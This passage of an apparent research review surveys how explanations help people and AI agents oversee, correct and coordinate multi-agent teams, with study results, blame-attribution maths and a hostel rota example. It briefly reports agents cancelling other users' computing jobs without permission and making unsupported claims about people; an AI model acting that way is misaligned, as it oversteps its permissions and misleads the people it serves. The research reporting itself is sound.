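| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59 | 73 | 59 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50 | 73 | 59 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45 | 64 | 27 | 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55 | 68 | 59 | 55 |
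| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 50 |

Correctness improved for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but action prediction got worse for three. Claude predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions with no explanation, and did worse than that with some of the explanations. The standard errors for the predictions are about 10 percentage points, so many of the differences for individual models could be due to chance.

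The scoring also favoured AXIS. AXIS produces a new explanation after each question to the simulator, and the table uses the one Claude had rated highest for correctness and general quality. A language model without AXIS had only one attempt. A real user would also have no judge to pick the best explanation.

AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle from view. The language models never tried making a car do something foolish, apparently because they treated all drivers as sensible. This weakness matters when looking for misaligned agents, since an agent with the wrong goal may well look irrational to someone who assumes it has the right one. AXIS also needs a simulator that predicts how every agent will react. If the simulated drivers are more cautious than the real ones, AXIS could give a convincing explanation of something that would not have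 happened.

### Dividing responsibility for a joint result

When a team fails, people often want to know how much each agent contributed. A common measure is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the difference it makes when it joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply counterfactual reasoning to two cars that reach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. They would have avoided the crash if either had stopped. The chance of failing to stop after braking would have been 20 per cent for car 1 and 60 per cent for car 2.

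Let v(S) be the probability of a crash if the cars in group S do what they actually did and any others do their best to prevent it:

| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash, v |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

There are two possible orders. If car 1 comes first, its failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1. The averages are

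car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for it. Car 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

That result depends on where the calculation starts. It starts at the junction and takes the chances of stopping as given, so it leaves out why car 2 was less likely to stop. If the reason was that car 2 had approached too fast, many people would blame it more. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

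There are also mathematical limits. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list four reasonable requirements:

- The blame adds up to the whole loss.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- An agent that makes no difference gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's result.

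They prove that no method can meet all four requirements. The Shapley value fails the last one, so an agent trained to minimise its share of the blame might learn to do its job worse. A simpler method, which assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone, meets the last requirement but not the first. If any one of four agents could have prevented a failure, each gets the full blame, and the total is four times the loss. If preventing the failure would have taken two of them, none of the agents is assigned any blame.

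Even a single decision can be hard to assess, because other agents react to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at one step and chosen a different treatment, the patient would have had an estimated 82 per cent chance of recovering. About 46 per cent of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition. It would be wrong to explain the whole effect by the treatment given at that step, and the same decision might help less in a team that reacted differently.

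For teams of language-model agents, researchers often ask another language model to read the log and find the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best prompted models chose the right step 52 per cent of the time in short logs and 39 per cent in longer ones. But there may not be one right step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Someone who expected the agents to search the web first will blame a different step from someone who was happy for them to start by writing code. Which step gets blamed then depends on what people wanted the agents to do, and the agents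 were supposed to learn this.

### Correcting a team

None of these studies shows that explanations brought a team of agents closer to what people wanted. In both of their studies, Boggess, Kraus and Feng asked participants questions about robots whose policies stayed the same, and they leave interactive use for future work. AXIS has not yet had human users. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to what a developer needs because it identifies the situations in which agents coordinate inconsistently, but it uses this information to test policies, not to train them.

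Correcting a team is also harder than correcting one agent. Suppose the operator of the three rescue robots sees from the diagram that they cleared the rubble before they rescued the victim, and wants the victim to come first. If the operator corrects only the drone, it will arrive early and wait, because robot 2 is still clearing rubble. If the operator corrects robot 2 as well, robot 1 may be left at the rubble with a job that takes two. Robot 1 then needs a new policy too, even though nothing in its own log shows a fault. An experiment on correcting teams would therefore have to measure what every agent did after the correction, including those the operator had seen no need to correct.

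## Do explanations help people and agents work as a team?

A person working alongside an agent has less time to study an explanation than someone looking at a diagram of a finished rescue mission, because the agent keeps acting while they read and the situation may have changed by the time they finish. The person and the agent also have to predict each other's actions. If a person and a robot head for the same narrow doorway, neither can choose well without some idea of what the other will do. An explanation can give the person that idea, but reading it takes attention away from the task. Studies of one-off advice don't capture this distraction, because nothing else happens while the person thinks.

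### Robots that learn from yes and no

Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing the whole loop, in which agents explain themselves, a person responds and the agents change. In their study, three robot scouts look for a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 squares, and each sees only the squares near it. In each round, every scout proposes a move, and a human commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate of the commander's values and act on it. They propose moves only once per round, so the commander can't steer them by rejecting everything until the right move comes up.

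Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from recorded demonstrations. The scouts instead start with a weight of 25 per cent on each of the four goals and learn from the commander's yes-or-no answers during the mission. They assume the commander is noisily rational, meaning that the commander usually accepts a proposal that would improve the team's result.

Suppose a proposal would add 4 points for saving time and lose 2 for exploring, and β, the commander's reliability, is 1. With equal weights of 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the commander has a 62 per cent chance of accepting. If the weights are instead 0.6 for time and 0.1 for exploring, the gain is 2.2 and the chance is 90 per cent. An acceptance is therefore evidence for the second set of weights, so the scouts shift their estimate towards it.

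The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers. The scouts work out how each combination would change their estimate, and assume that the commander tends to pick the one that brings it closest to the true values. This lets them also learn from the answers the commander didn't give. Since the scouts don't know the true values, they use their newly updated estimate instead, and adjust it further in the direction that distinguishes the actual answers from the alternatives.

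Yuan and colleagues' scouts propose the plan that is best according to their current estimate of the commander's priorities, which also shows the commander what that estimate is. If all three scouts ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see that the estimate is wrong. An agent built only to learn quickly would instead ask about whatever it was least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues rejected this approach because uncertain proposals could make the scouts look unreliable.

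To explain a proposal, the program fills in a sentence template with the plan's expected results and the scouts' current estimate. Commanders rate their satisfaction after each round, and the program uses the ratings to predict which kinds of sentence each commander will find helpful. It also shortens messages it has already given.

The experiment compared three groups of 45 students. It measured the scouts' learning with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings in the same way as the score Muslimani and colleagues used for reward functions.

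| What the commander saw | Match between the scouts' estimate and the true values (τ) | Did the commander's picture of the scouts' values improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No |
| Proposals and their main benefit | 0.4 | Yes |
| Proposals, benefits, costs and changes in the scouts' estimate | 0.5 | Yes, and it became the most accurate |

If no goals are tied, these values of τ mean that the scouts ordered 60, 70 and 75 per cent of the pairs of goals correctly. The gap between the groups with and without explanations appeared a quarter of the way through the game and lasted until the end. The scouts did not learn significantly better with one kind of explanation than with the other.

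The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so the improvement came from people's answers. This is better evidence than the coffee-robot study that explanations improve people's corrections, because most of the benefit in that study came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations.

But the commanders who understood the scouts best did not teach them significantly better than commanders who saw brief explanations. Information about the proposals may have helped more than insight into the scouts' values. For example, a commander could learn from a brief explanation that a route is among the fastest 1 per cent, which is hard to judge from a line on a map. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders had no attention left for more detail, or that eight possible replies were too few for a deeper understanding to make a difference.

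The researchers assigned the commanders their values and displayed them on the screen. Explanations made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on the team's performance for future work.

### When the task doesn't wait

The scouts stayed where they were while the commander read, but the team in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) had to work under time pressure. A person and an agent built a house together in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The house needed 89 objects of eight kinds. The agent could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could put them in place.

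The agent used two small decision trees, one to infer what the person was doing and the other to choose its own action. The researchers compared three versions of the agent. One gave no explanation, one displayed a short phrase about its current decision, and one displayed both trees with the active branches highlighted. In every version, the person could see the game from the agent's viewpoint.

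First, 48 people watched recordings that stopped every two minutes for questions. Explanations didn't help them perceive what was happening, which they could already see on the screen. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the agent's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house alone and then once with each version of the agent. Their solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers classified 17 people as experts and 13 as novices. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with no explanation or with the trees. Explanations made experts significantly slower, and seeing both trees slowed them more than seeing only the tree that determined the agent's actions.

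So one version best prepared people to predict the agent, but another helped them build fastest. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do, so the effort of reading about it outweighed the benefit. The researchers had used a pilot study to tune the agent to be highly collaborative, which may have made this more likely. Experts might have learned more from the trees if the agent had had the wrong goal.

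Participants' opinions would have predicted these results poorly, since both novices and experts rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the silent one. The split between novices and experts was post hoc and both groups were small, so the difference needs confirmation. Participants also could not message the agent, so if an explanation showed that it was collecting the wrong material, they could only work around it.

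### An agent that announces its next step

The Minecraft agent followed hand-written rules. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations from an agent that had learned its policy. Their agent plays Overcooked, the soup-making game, and has two levels. A manager picks one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and a worker carries it out. The agent can therefore announce its subtask without a separate program to guess at its reasons.

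In a pilot study, people couldn't keep up with announcements at every step, so the researchers limited the announcements to one every six seconds, at moments when they might help the partner, for example when the person was in the way or the agent changed its subtask. In the main experiment, 14 people played with a silent agent, 14 saw the announcements as text and 10 heard them. Each person played four games of 80 seconds.

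| Agent | Average score | Improvement per game (points) | Bond with the agent (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 125 | 4.6 | 4.65 |
| Text | 113 | 8.0 | 4.26 |
| Speech | 116 | 11.2 | 3.23 |

The announcements had no significant effect on performance. Fernandes and Sardinha see the faster improvement as a possible sign that explanations help people adapt (p = 0.087 for both kinds of announcement against the silent agent). But people with announcements may just have been catching up after a worse start. If each group improved steadily, these averages imply that they started about 18 points behind people with the silent agent and finished about 4 points behind.

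The only clear result was that people felt less of a bond with the agent that spoke. Text announcements had no such effect, perhaps because several people didn't notice them until the later games. The researchers think speech makes an agent seem like a partner whose words are commitments, but this agent's manager chose again at every step. An announcement could therefore be accurate when the agent made it and wrong a moment later. One participant who read the announcements as text complained that the agent kept saying it was "going to do A and then did B ...".

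These announcements faithfully reported the subtask driving the agent, but people heard them as promises. The speech group had only 10 people. The voices also varied with each person's web browser, so unpleasant voices may also have contributed.

Participants asked for two things that the announcements didn't provide:

- **Commitments that hold.** One person said that they couldn't coordinate with the agent because it could only guess what they wanted and they couldn't tell it to do anything else. They wanted to divide the work. This requires each side to know what the other will do after the current subtask, and to be able to count on it.
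- **A response to their own mistakes.** Another wanted the agent to notice when the person had made a mistake, and then wait or suggest a correction. If someone is blocking the way, "Get out the way" is more useful than "I'm trying to serve a plate."

Fernandes and Sardinha conclude that the agent has to change, because rewording its explanations can't turn a momentary choice into a plan. They propose adding a model of the human partner's actions and goals, and a manager that commits to a subtask for longer. But longer commitments have a drawback. If the person has already filled the pot, an agent that still brings the onion it promised wastes its time and may get in the way. It could instead break its promise and explain why.

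### Explaining a change of plan

Explaining a plan before the task starts, as in model reconciliation, takes no attention away from the task. But the plan may change once the team gets to work. In a search experiment by Aaquib Tabrez and colleagues, drones recommended routes to a human teammate, and participants often wanted an explanation when the route suddenly changed. In the thesis *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers (2024) develops a way to decide when to give one. Luebbers calls these explanations justifications, meaning they respond to a mismatch in expectations and aim to convince or influence the person.

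The method gives a justification only if its estimated value is greater than its cost in interruption and effort. The value depends on two mismatches:

D = |expected reward of the new route − reward the person expects from their own route|

T = Σ γᵈ

The sum in T covers every square that lies on one route but not the other. Here d is the distance from the person to the square, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives nearby changes more weight. The value of the justification is the largest of three quantities: D times a constant, T times a constant, and a weighted sum of D and T. The drones can't observe the route the person has in mind, so they assume it is the last one they recommended.

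Suppose γ is 0.5 and the routes differ in four squares. T is 1.5 if the squares are at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2, but only about 0.09 if they are at distances 5, 5, 6 and 6. A drone might then justify a sudden turn at the next corner but not a change at the far end of the map.

In a test of the timing, 10 graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of a treasure hunt with 21 turns and rated the usefulness of each justification from 1 to 5. Justifications on every turn scored 2.34 on average, and those on every fourth turn scored 2.74. The new method scored 4.16 with the same number of justifications as the every-fourth-turn version, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments, not just from interrupting less. However, the students were only watching, so they didn't have to split their attention between the explanations and playing.

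A second study compared two kinds of justification. One described the surroundings, such as the chance of finding treasure in each place. The other compared the results of following the old and new recommendations. People rated the first kind as more trustworthy, more helpful and easier to interpret, but they followed the recommendations more often when given the second.

Higher compliance helps the team only if the drones are right. Luebbers suggests that facts about the surroundings may suit less reliable robots, because they encourage people to think for themselves. Like model reconciliation, the method is also limited because it moves the person's plan towards the robot's. Luebbers leaves the problem of letting people send information back for future work. Until then, a person who sees that a drone has misunderstood the mission can ignore its advice but cannot correct the drone.

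### How much teammates depend on each other

A person needs to know more about an agent's plans when their own next step depends on those plans. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, distinguishes hard from soft dependence. Dependence is hard when one teammate lacks something the job requires. For example, a drone may be able to find victims but not carry them. Dependence is soft when each teammate could do the job alone but they would do it better together.

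The thesis also distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explanation, which means clarifying it. For example, a rescue robot is transparent if it reports that it will search the kitchen, and it explains itself if it adds that nobody has searched there yet.

In an online experiment, 72 people worked with a simulated rescue robot on two tasks, one with high dependence and one with low. The robot either stayed silent, reported what it was doing, reported what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to the time pressure and to how relevant the messages were. Communication generally increased people's trust in the robot and their understanding of it, with no sign of a higher workload. Giving reasons also made people rely on the robot more.

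The benefit of giving reasons varied with how much team members depended on each other. When dependence was high, a robot that gave reasons improved people's awareness of the situation compared with a silent one; neither of the other styles did so. Awareness was also more strongly associated with team performance when dependence was high. Giving reasons therefore seems most useful in closely dependent teams, although an association doesn't show that greater awareness improved performance.

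High dependence also reduced trust, reliance and performance, and increased workload. People who depend heavily on an agent therefore have more use for its reasons but may have less attention to spare for them. Verhagen suggests that an agent could report only what it is doing when people are busy, and give reasons when they have time or when their mental model is poor.

This may help explain the difference between the results for the scouts and the Minecraft agent. The commander couldn't explore the map and the scouts didn't know the commander's values, so their dependence was hard. The Minecraft players could all build the house alone, and had just done so. For the experts in particular, an explanation was useful only if it saved more time than it took to read. The two experiments also differed in their pace and in what they measured, so the difference can't be attributed to dependence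 alone.

### Reviewing the task afterwards

Explanations can distract people during a task, so teams can leave some of them until it is over. Soldiers and medical teams already do this in after-action reviews, in which they discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. A robot usually can't contribute much to such a discussion, so researchers have built tools that show what the robot did and why.

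In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested one such tool with 66 people. Each person supervised two simulated self-driving vehicles on a mission, took over when a vehicle needed help, and corrected its mistakes in identifying target objects. They then reviewed four episodes from that mission and completed a second mission on a new map. One group reviewed the episodes in a replay that used colours to show hazards and whether each vehicle was driving itself, slowing down or waiting for help. Another group watched an ordinary screen recording, and the third only heard a description.

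Performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 on the researchers' combined score, but the differences between the three kinds of review were not statistically significant. The average improvement was 24 per cent with the new tool, 16 per cent with the recording and 20 per cent with the description. Among people whose awareness of the situation was below average in the first mission, awareness improved by 72 per cent with the tool and 22 per cent with the recording. The differences within this group were not statistically significant either, but they are a reason to test the tool on people who are struggling.

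Every participant had a review, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. The experimenter also told people in all three groups what they should have done. That instruction may have mattered more than seeing events from the vehicles' perspective, which would explain why a spoken description worked about as well as the replay.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets people ask their own questions. After a Minecraft building task, it plays synchronised videos from the person's and the agent's viewpoints, with marks on the timeline where the agent made a decision. The person can stop the video and question a language model, which answers from a log of the game and a description of how the agent works. For example, someone who notices that the agent kept chopping wood when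 the team already had enough might ask which part of its decision tree was active then.

Gu and colleagues have proposed an experiment but not reported one. Teams would build three houses, with or without the tool between attempts, and the researchers could plant faults in the agent to see whether people found the cause. This would test whether teams improve over several rounds, which researchers have seldom studied. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents. Most concerned roles and coordination, and few looked at how teams form or improve over time.

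A review could also improve the agent. Gu and colleagues suggest using the transcript of a person's questions to update the agent's policy, either by having a language model edit the decision tree or by designing a new reward function. A question about the wood could then lead the agent to stop chopping when there is enough. But the person may have asked only because they hadn't realised that the roof needed more wood, so the agent would have to find out whether the question was a complaint before changing anything.

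## What happens when the people involved want different things?

When someone objects to an agent's plan, the agent has a good reason to change it. But if the plan affects several people, a change that suits one may make it worse for another.

Suppose that Ruth, Tom and Leila run the front desk of a hostel, and an AI assistant plans their rota. Each of them works one shift. They have told the assistant how much they would mind each shift, from 0 (not at all) to 10:

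| | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Tom | impossible | 2 | 9 |
| Leila | 2 | impossible | 8 |

That leaves three possible rotas:

| Early | Late | Night | Ruth's score | Tom's score | Leila's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Tom | Ruth | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Leila | Ruth | Tom | 3 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Ruth | Tom | Leila | 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

The assistant puts Ruth on nights because that rota has the lowest total score. Ruth says she would rather work lates. If the assistant treats this as a correction, it will swap her shift with Tom's, which lowers her score from 5 to 3 but raises his from 2 to 9. Ruth described her wishes accurately and the assistant followed them, yet the new rota is further from what Tom wants. If he objects too, the assistant could swap them back.

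The same conflict can arise when much more is at stake. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents organising medical aid after an earthquake. A charity wants the aid to go where the need is greatest, while each government wants its own citizens to come first.

Better information about what each person wants would not resolve these conflicts. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that combining different people's values is a normative problem, not merely one of optimisation. It calls for explanations to include the trade-off the agent chose and the values it considered. The hostel's assistant could explain that it kept the total as low as possible. Ruth might reply that she also worked nights last week and that they should take turns. She would be disputing the assistant's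 rule, even if it had all three people's scores right.

### What an explanation gives away

A decision for a single user can be justified as the best one for them, but explaining a decision to a group means justifying a compromise to people who could have done better under a different one. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* and argue that such explanations should take account of fairness, envy and privacy.

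In one example, an app proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice, who will get out first. Bob is annoyed. The app could tell him that the stop adds only five minutes to his journey, or that sharing saves him $10. It could also tell him that Alice is paying $30 to his $25, or that she teaches at 8 am and would be late if the taxi dropped him first. The facts about Alice may make the arrangement seem fairer to Bob, but by sharing them the app would let a stranger know what she pays and when she has to be at work.

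Ruth envies Tom in the hostel example because she would prefer his shift to her own. Each of the three rotas leaves somebody wanting a colleague's shift, so the assistant can't avoid envy and can only explain why it chose this rota.

Suppose Tom dislikes nights because he looks after his father then, which he has told the assistant but not his colleagues. The assistant could tell Ruth only that Tom would mind nights far more than she does, but that still reveals his preference. Leaving out his name wouldn't help, because the swap she suggested affects only the two of them. If the assistant says only that it chose the lowest total, Ruth can work out that the swap would raise Tom's score by more than the 2 points it would take off hers. She also can't check the total without seeing the others' scores.

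Kraus and colleagues suggest that how much a system should reveal to one person about another may depend on their relationship. They ask whether a scheduling system should tell a teacher about a colleague's constraints if the two are friends, and whether it should do so if both are new to the school.

### "Why not give it to Tom?"

A person who dislikes a decision often has an alternative in mind. *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a system that allocates tasks and lets team members propose alternatives. When someone proposes one, the system gives a contrastive explanation, showing why the original allocation is better for that person than the one they proposed.

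The system chooses the allocation by simulating a negotiation. Members take turns to make offers, and each rejects an offer if they expect to do better by holding out. The system calls an allocation fair if everyone would accept it. When a member proposes an alternative, the system simulates what would happen next, using everyone's true costs. In the hostel, it could go like this:

1. **The alternative.** Ruth proposes that Tom work nights while she works lates. She believes he minds the two shifts equally.
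2. **The response.** Tom would refuse, because nights cost him 9 and he could hold out for lates at 2.
3. **The result.** Apart from the original, the only rota left puts Leila on nights and Ruth on earlies.
4. **The comparison.** Earlies would cost Ruth 7, and the original night shift costs her 5.

In general, if o is the original allocation and ô is the one that the negotiation would end with, the explanation succeeds when

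C(ô) ≥ C(o)

where C is the cost to the person who objected. Zahedi and colleagues prove that the system can always find such an explanation, given the true costs and their assumptions about how people negotiate.

They tested it with 38 students, who imagined dividing the work of cooking a restaurant meal and of a class project. Most judged the system's allocation to be fair. Those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5:

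| Explanation | Cooking: easy to understand | Cooking: convincing | Project: easy to understand | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others would reject your proposal | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs for every allocation | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Simulated negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

In the cooking task, the simulated negotiation was as convincing and as easy to understand as the full list of costs. In the larger project, it was more convincing but harder to understand. In another study, 40 graduate students considered how to divide the work of writing a paper. Those who objected saw only the simulated negotiation, and on average found it understandable and moderately convincing.

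These ratings came from the minority who disagreed with the allocation, and nobody had to do the allocated work. The study also measured whether the explanation convinced people, but not whether it was sound. If nights have recently become harder for Ruth and her score for them should now be 8, earlies at 7 would be an improvement. The argument against her proposal would then be wrong, but the system would keep giving it until somebody updated her score. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that an objection could start a conversation that reveals such preferences, but they leave this for future work.

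### Explaining a vote to the people who lost

Groups often settle disagreements by voting, and then someone has to explain the result to those who lost. *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested such explanations on 465 people. Each played one of 29 voters ranking three brands of cereal and earned a bonus that depended on which brand won, which was never their first choice.

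Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw reasons either written by people or chosen by a program from six standard measures of a good winner, such as having the fewest last places or beating each rival head to head. Both kinds of explanation made people more satisfied with the result and more likely to accept it, closing between 13 and 22 per cent of the gap between the average rating without an explanation and the maximum rating. The explanations helped most when the person's last choice had won. Only the program's reasons significantly reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won.

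But the researchers sometimes declared different winners from the same ballots, which is possible because voting rules can disagree. For example, one brand could have the most first places, 13 out of 29, while 15 of the 29 voters prefer another brand to it. The program found a true reason in favour of either winner. Such an explanation can therefore make people more willing to accept a result without showing that the group should have used that voting rule.

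Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied "losers' consent", people's acceptance of a decision as legitimate even though it went against them. In their experiment, 181 people voted on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. About half saw a chart of other participants' predicted views and could listen to those participants describe their experiences in recorded interviews with an AI.

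People who saw the chart trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood them better, by 0.77. The effect on their willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller and less certain (0.34, p = 0.06). Their support for the policies did not measurably change.

The researchers staged the decisions by choosing which profiles to display, so that the crowd appeared to oppose whatever each participant wanted. The same proposal could therefore pass for one person and fail for another. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it also shows that greater trust is not evidence that a decision reflects what a group wants. In interviews afterwards, some participants asked for reasons beyond the majority vote, and for chances to revise proposals or vote again.

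Researchers still know little about which explanations work best. In the lecture slides *Explainability in Social Choice*, Endriss (2024) writes that "we don't really know (yet)" what makes an explanation convincing. Boixel and Endriss, in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, propose justifying a choice step by step from stated principles, which would at least give people a principle to dispute.

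### Fairness from inside the team

People also judge fairness differently when the decision affects them. In an experiment on dividing a public budget, *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) found that under one of the voting rules, people tended to rate results as fairer when they gained more themselves.

*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. In a virtual bakery, a simulated robot gave out two kinds of decorating work, one easy and one hard. Participants believed their teammate was another person, but it was also simulated. One version of the robot maximised output, while the other tried to balance how often each teammate got work they were good at and work they liked. The researchers' formula predicted that people would give the balanced version a fairness rating of 7 out of 7. The six participants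 gave it 3.33 on average, and gave the efficient version 2.67. The most capable people wanted more of the work they did best, and comments showed that people also considered how difficult the tasks were, which the robot ignored.

For a second study, with seven participants, the researchers changed the balanced version to weigh efficiency against a different idea of fairness. They also told participants what each robot took into account. Participants rated overall fairness at 5.00 for the new version and 4.86 for the efficient one. The efficient robot's rating was more than two points higher than in the first study, although it followed the same rule. Telling people about the rule may have helped, but the participants and the kind of team were also different, and the samples were too small for statistical tests. The researchers asked four people which robot they would choose next time, and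 two chose the new version and two the efficient one.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Ruth, Tom and Leila could each have their own assistant instead of sharing one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios in which users' requests competed for something limited. Either a single agent received everyone's requests, or each user had an agent that could message the other agents.

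| Shared resource | Measure (per cent) | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, compared with the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

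In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

Agents often acted before they had read one another's messages. The request had reached the ordering agent in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. When researchers reran failed cases and made the agent read its messages first, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun.

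The study did not test explanations to users, so it doesn't show that a shared agent would explain compromises better. It does suggest that an explanation would have to cover more than one agent's reasoning. If Tom's assistant sent his objection and Ruth's assistant never read it, an explanation based only on Ruth's assistant's reasoning would leave out why the rota didn't reflect his objection. The explanation could also be false. When the researchers used Claude Opus 5 to check the Claude teams' attempts at arranging meals and trips, it judged that in more than half of them an agent had made a claim about a person that the agent's information did not support.

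A shared agent has access to everyone's requests, so it is better placed to explain the trade-off. But it also holds everyone's private information, and its higher scores don't mean that every user would accept its choices. In the computing task, some agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and those attempts usually scored higher for the group.

### Accepting a decision and changing it

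Most of these experiments measured whether people found a decision fair, satisfying or convincing. Acceptance matters because a group can't reopen every decision until everyone gets their first choice. But if Ruth accepts the rota, the assistant learns nothing new about her. As with advice from an AI system, her acceptance is an improvement only if the decision deserves it. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a study of people dividing a budget with the help of an algorithm, some participants were confused and wanted more explanation, while many simply trusted the algorithm. People who trust it without understanding it are unlikely to notice a mistake.

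An agent can improve only if people can change its decisions by contesting them. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of control alongside explanations. After an algorithm divided goods among people, they could redistribute the goods to account for circumstances the algorithm had missed.

The right response depends on the objection. If Ruth was wrong about how Tom feels, she can learn that from the explanation, and the rota can stay as it is. If the assistant has an old score for her, she should be able to correct it and have the assistant plan the rota again. But if she thinks they should take turns, the assistant shouldn't adopt her rule just because she complained, since Tom and Leila need a say as well.

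Letting people change the result also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Once Ruth has seen the simulated negotiation, she can work out that a score of 8 for nights would defeat the argument against her. If she gives that score and the assistant accepts it, Leila could end up working nights. The assistant could ask Ruth for her reasons before changing the score, but she may not want to give them, just as Tom didn't want his colleagues to know about his father.

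## Can AI agents keep one another aligned by explaining themselves?

If Ruth, Tom and Leila each had an assistant, most of the explaining would happen between the assistants, before anyone saw a rota. Agents built on language models usually can't see one another's reasoning, because each has its own conversation with the underlying model. They learn only what the other agents write in messages or save in a shared folder.

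If AI agents explain their reasons, they might catch one another's errors. People could also benefit, because the reasons are in ordinary language. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that this keeps a group of agents open to inspection, since a researcher can read what the agents wrote and ask them why they acted. How much the explanations help depends on whether they are true and how agents respond to them.

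### When agents persuade one another

In one common arrangement, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared this kind of discussion with a simple vote that used the same amount of computation. Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two models and by a smaller, inconclusive amount in a third. In all three models, it made unanimous wrong answers more common. After a discussion, three agents' answers were equivalent to roughly one independent opinion, but a person who saw them agree might mistake them for three.

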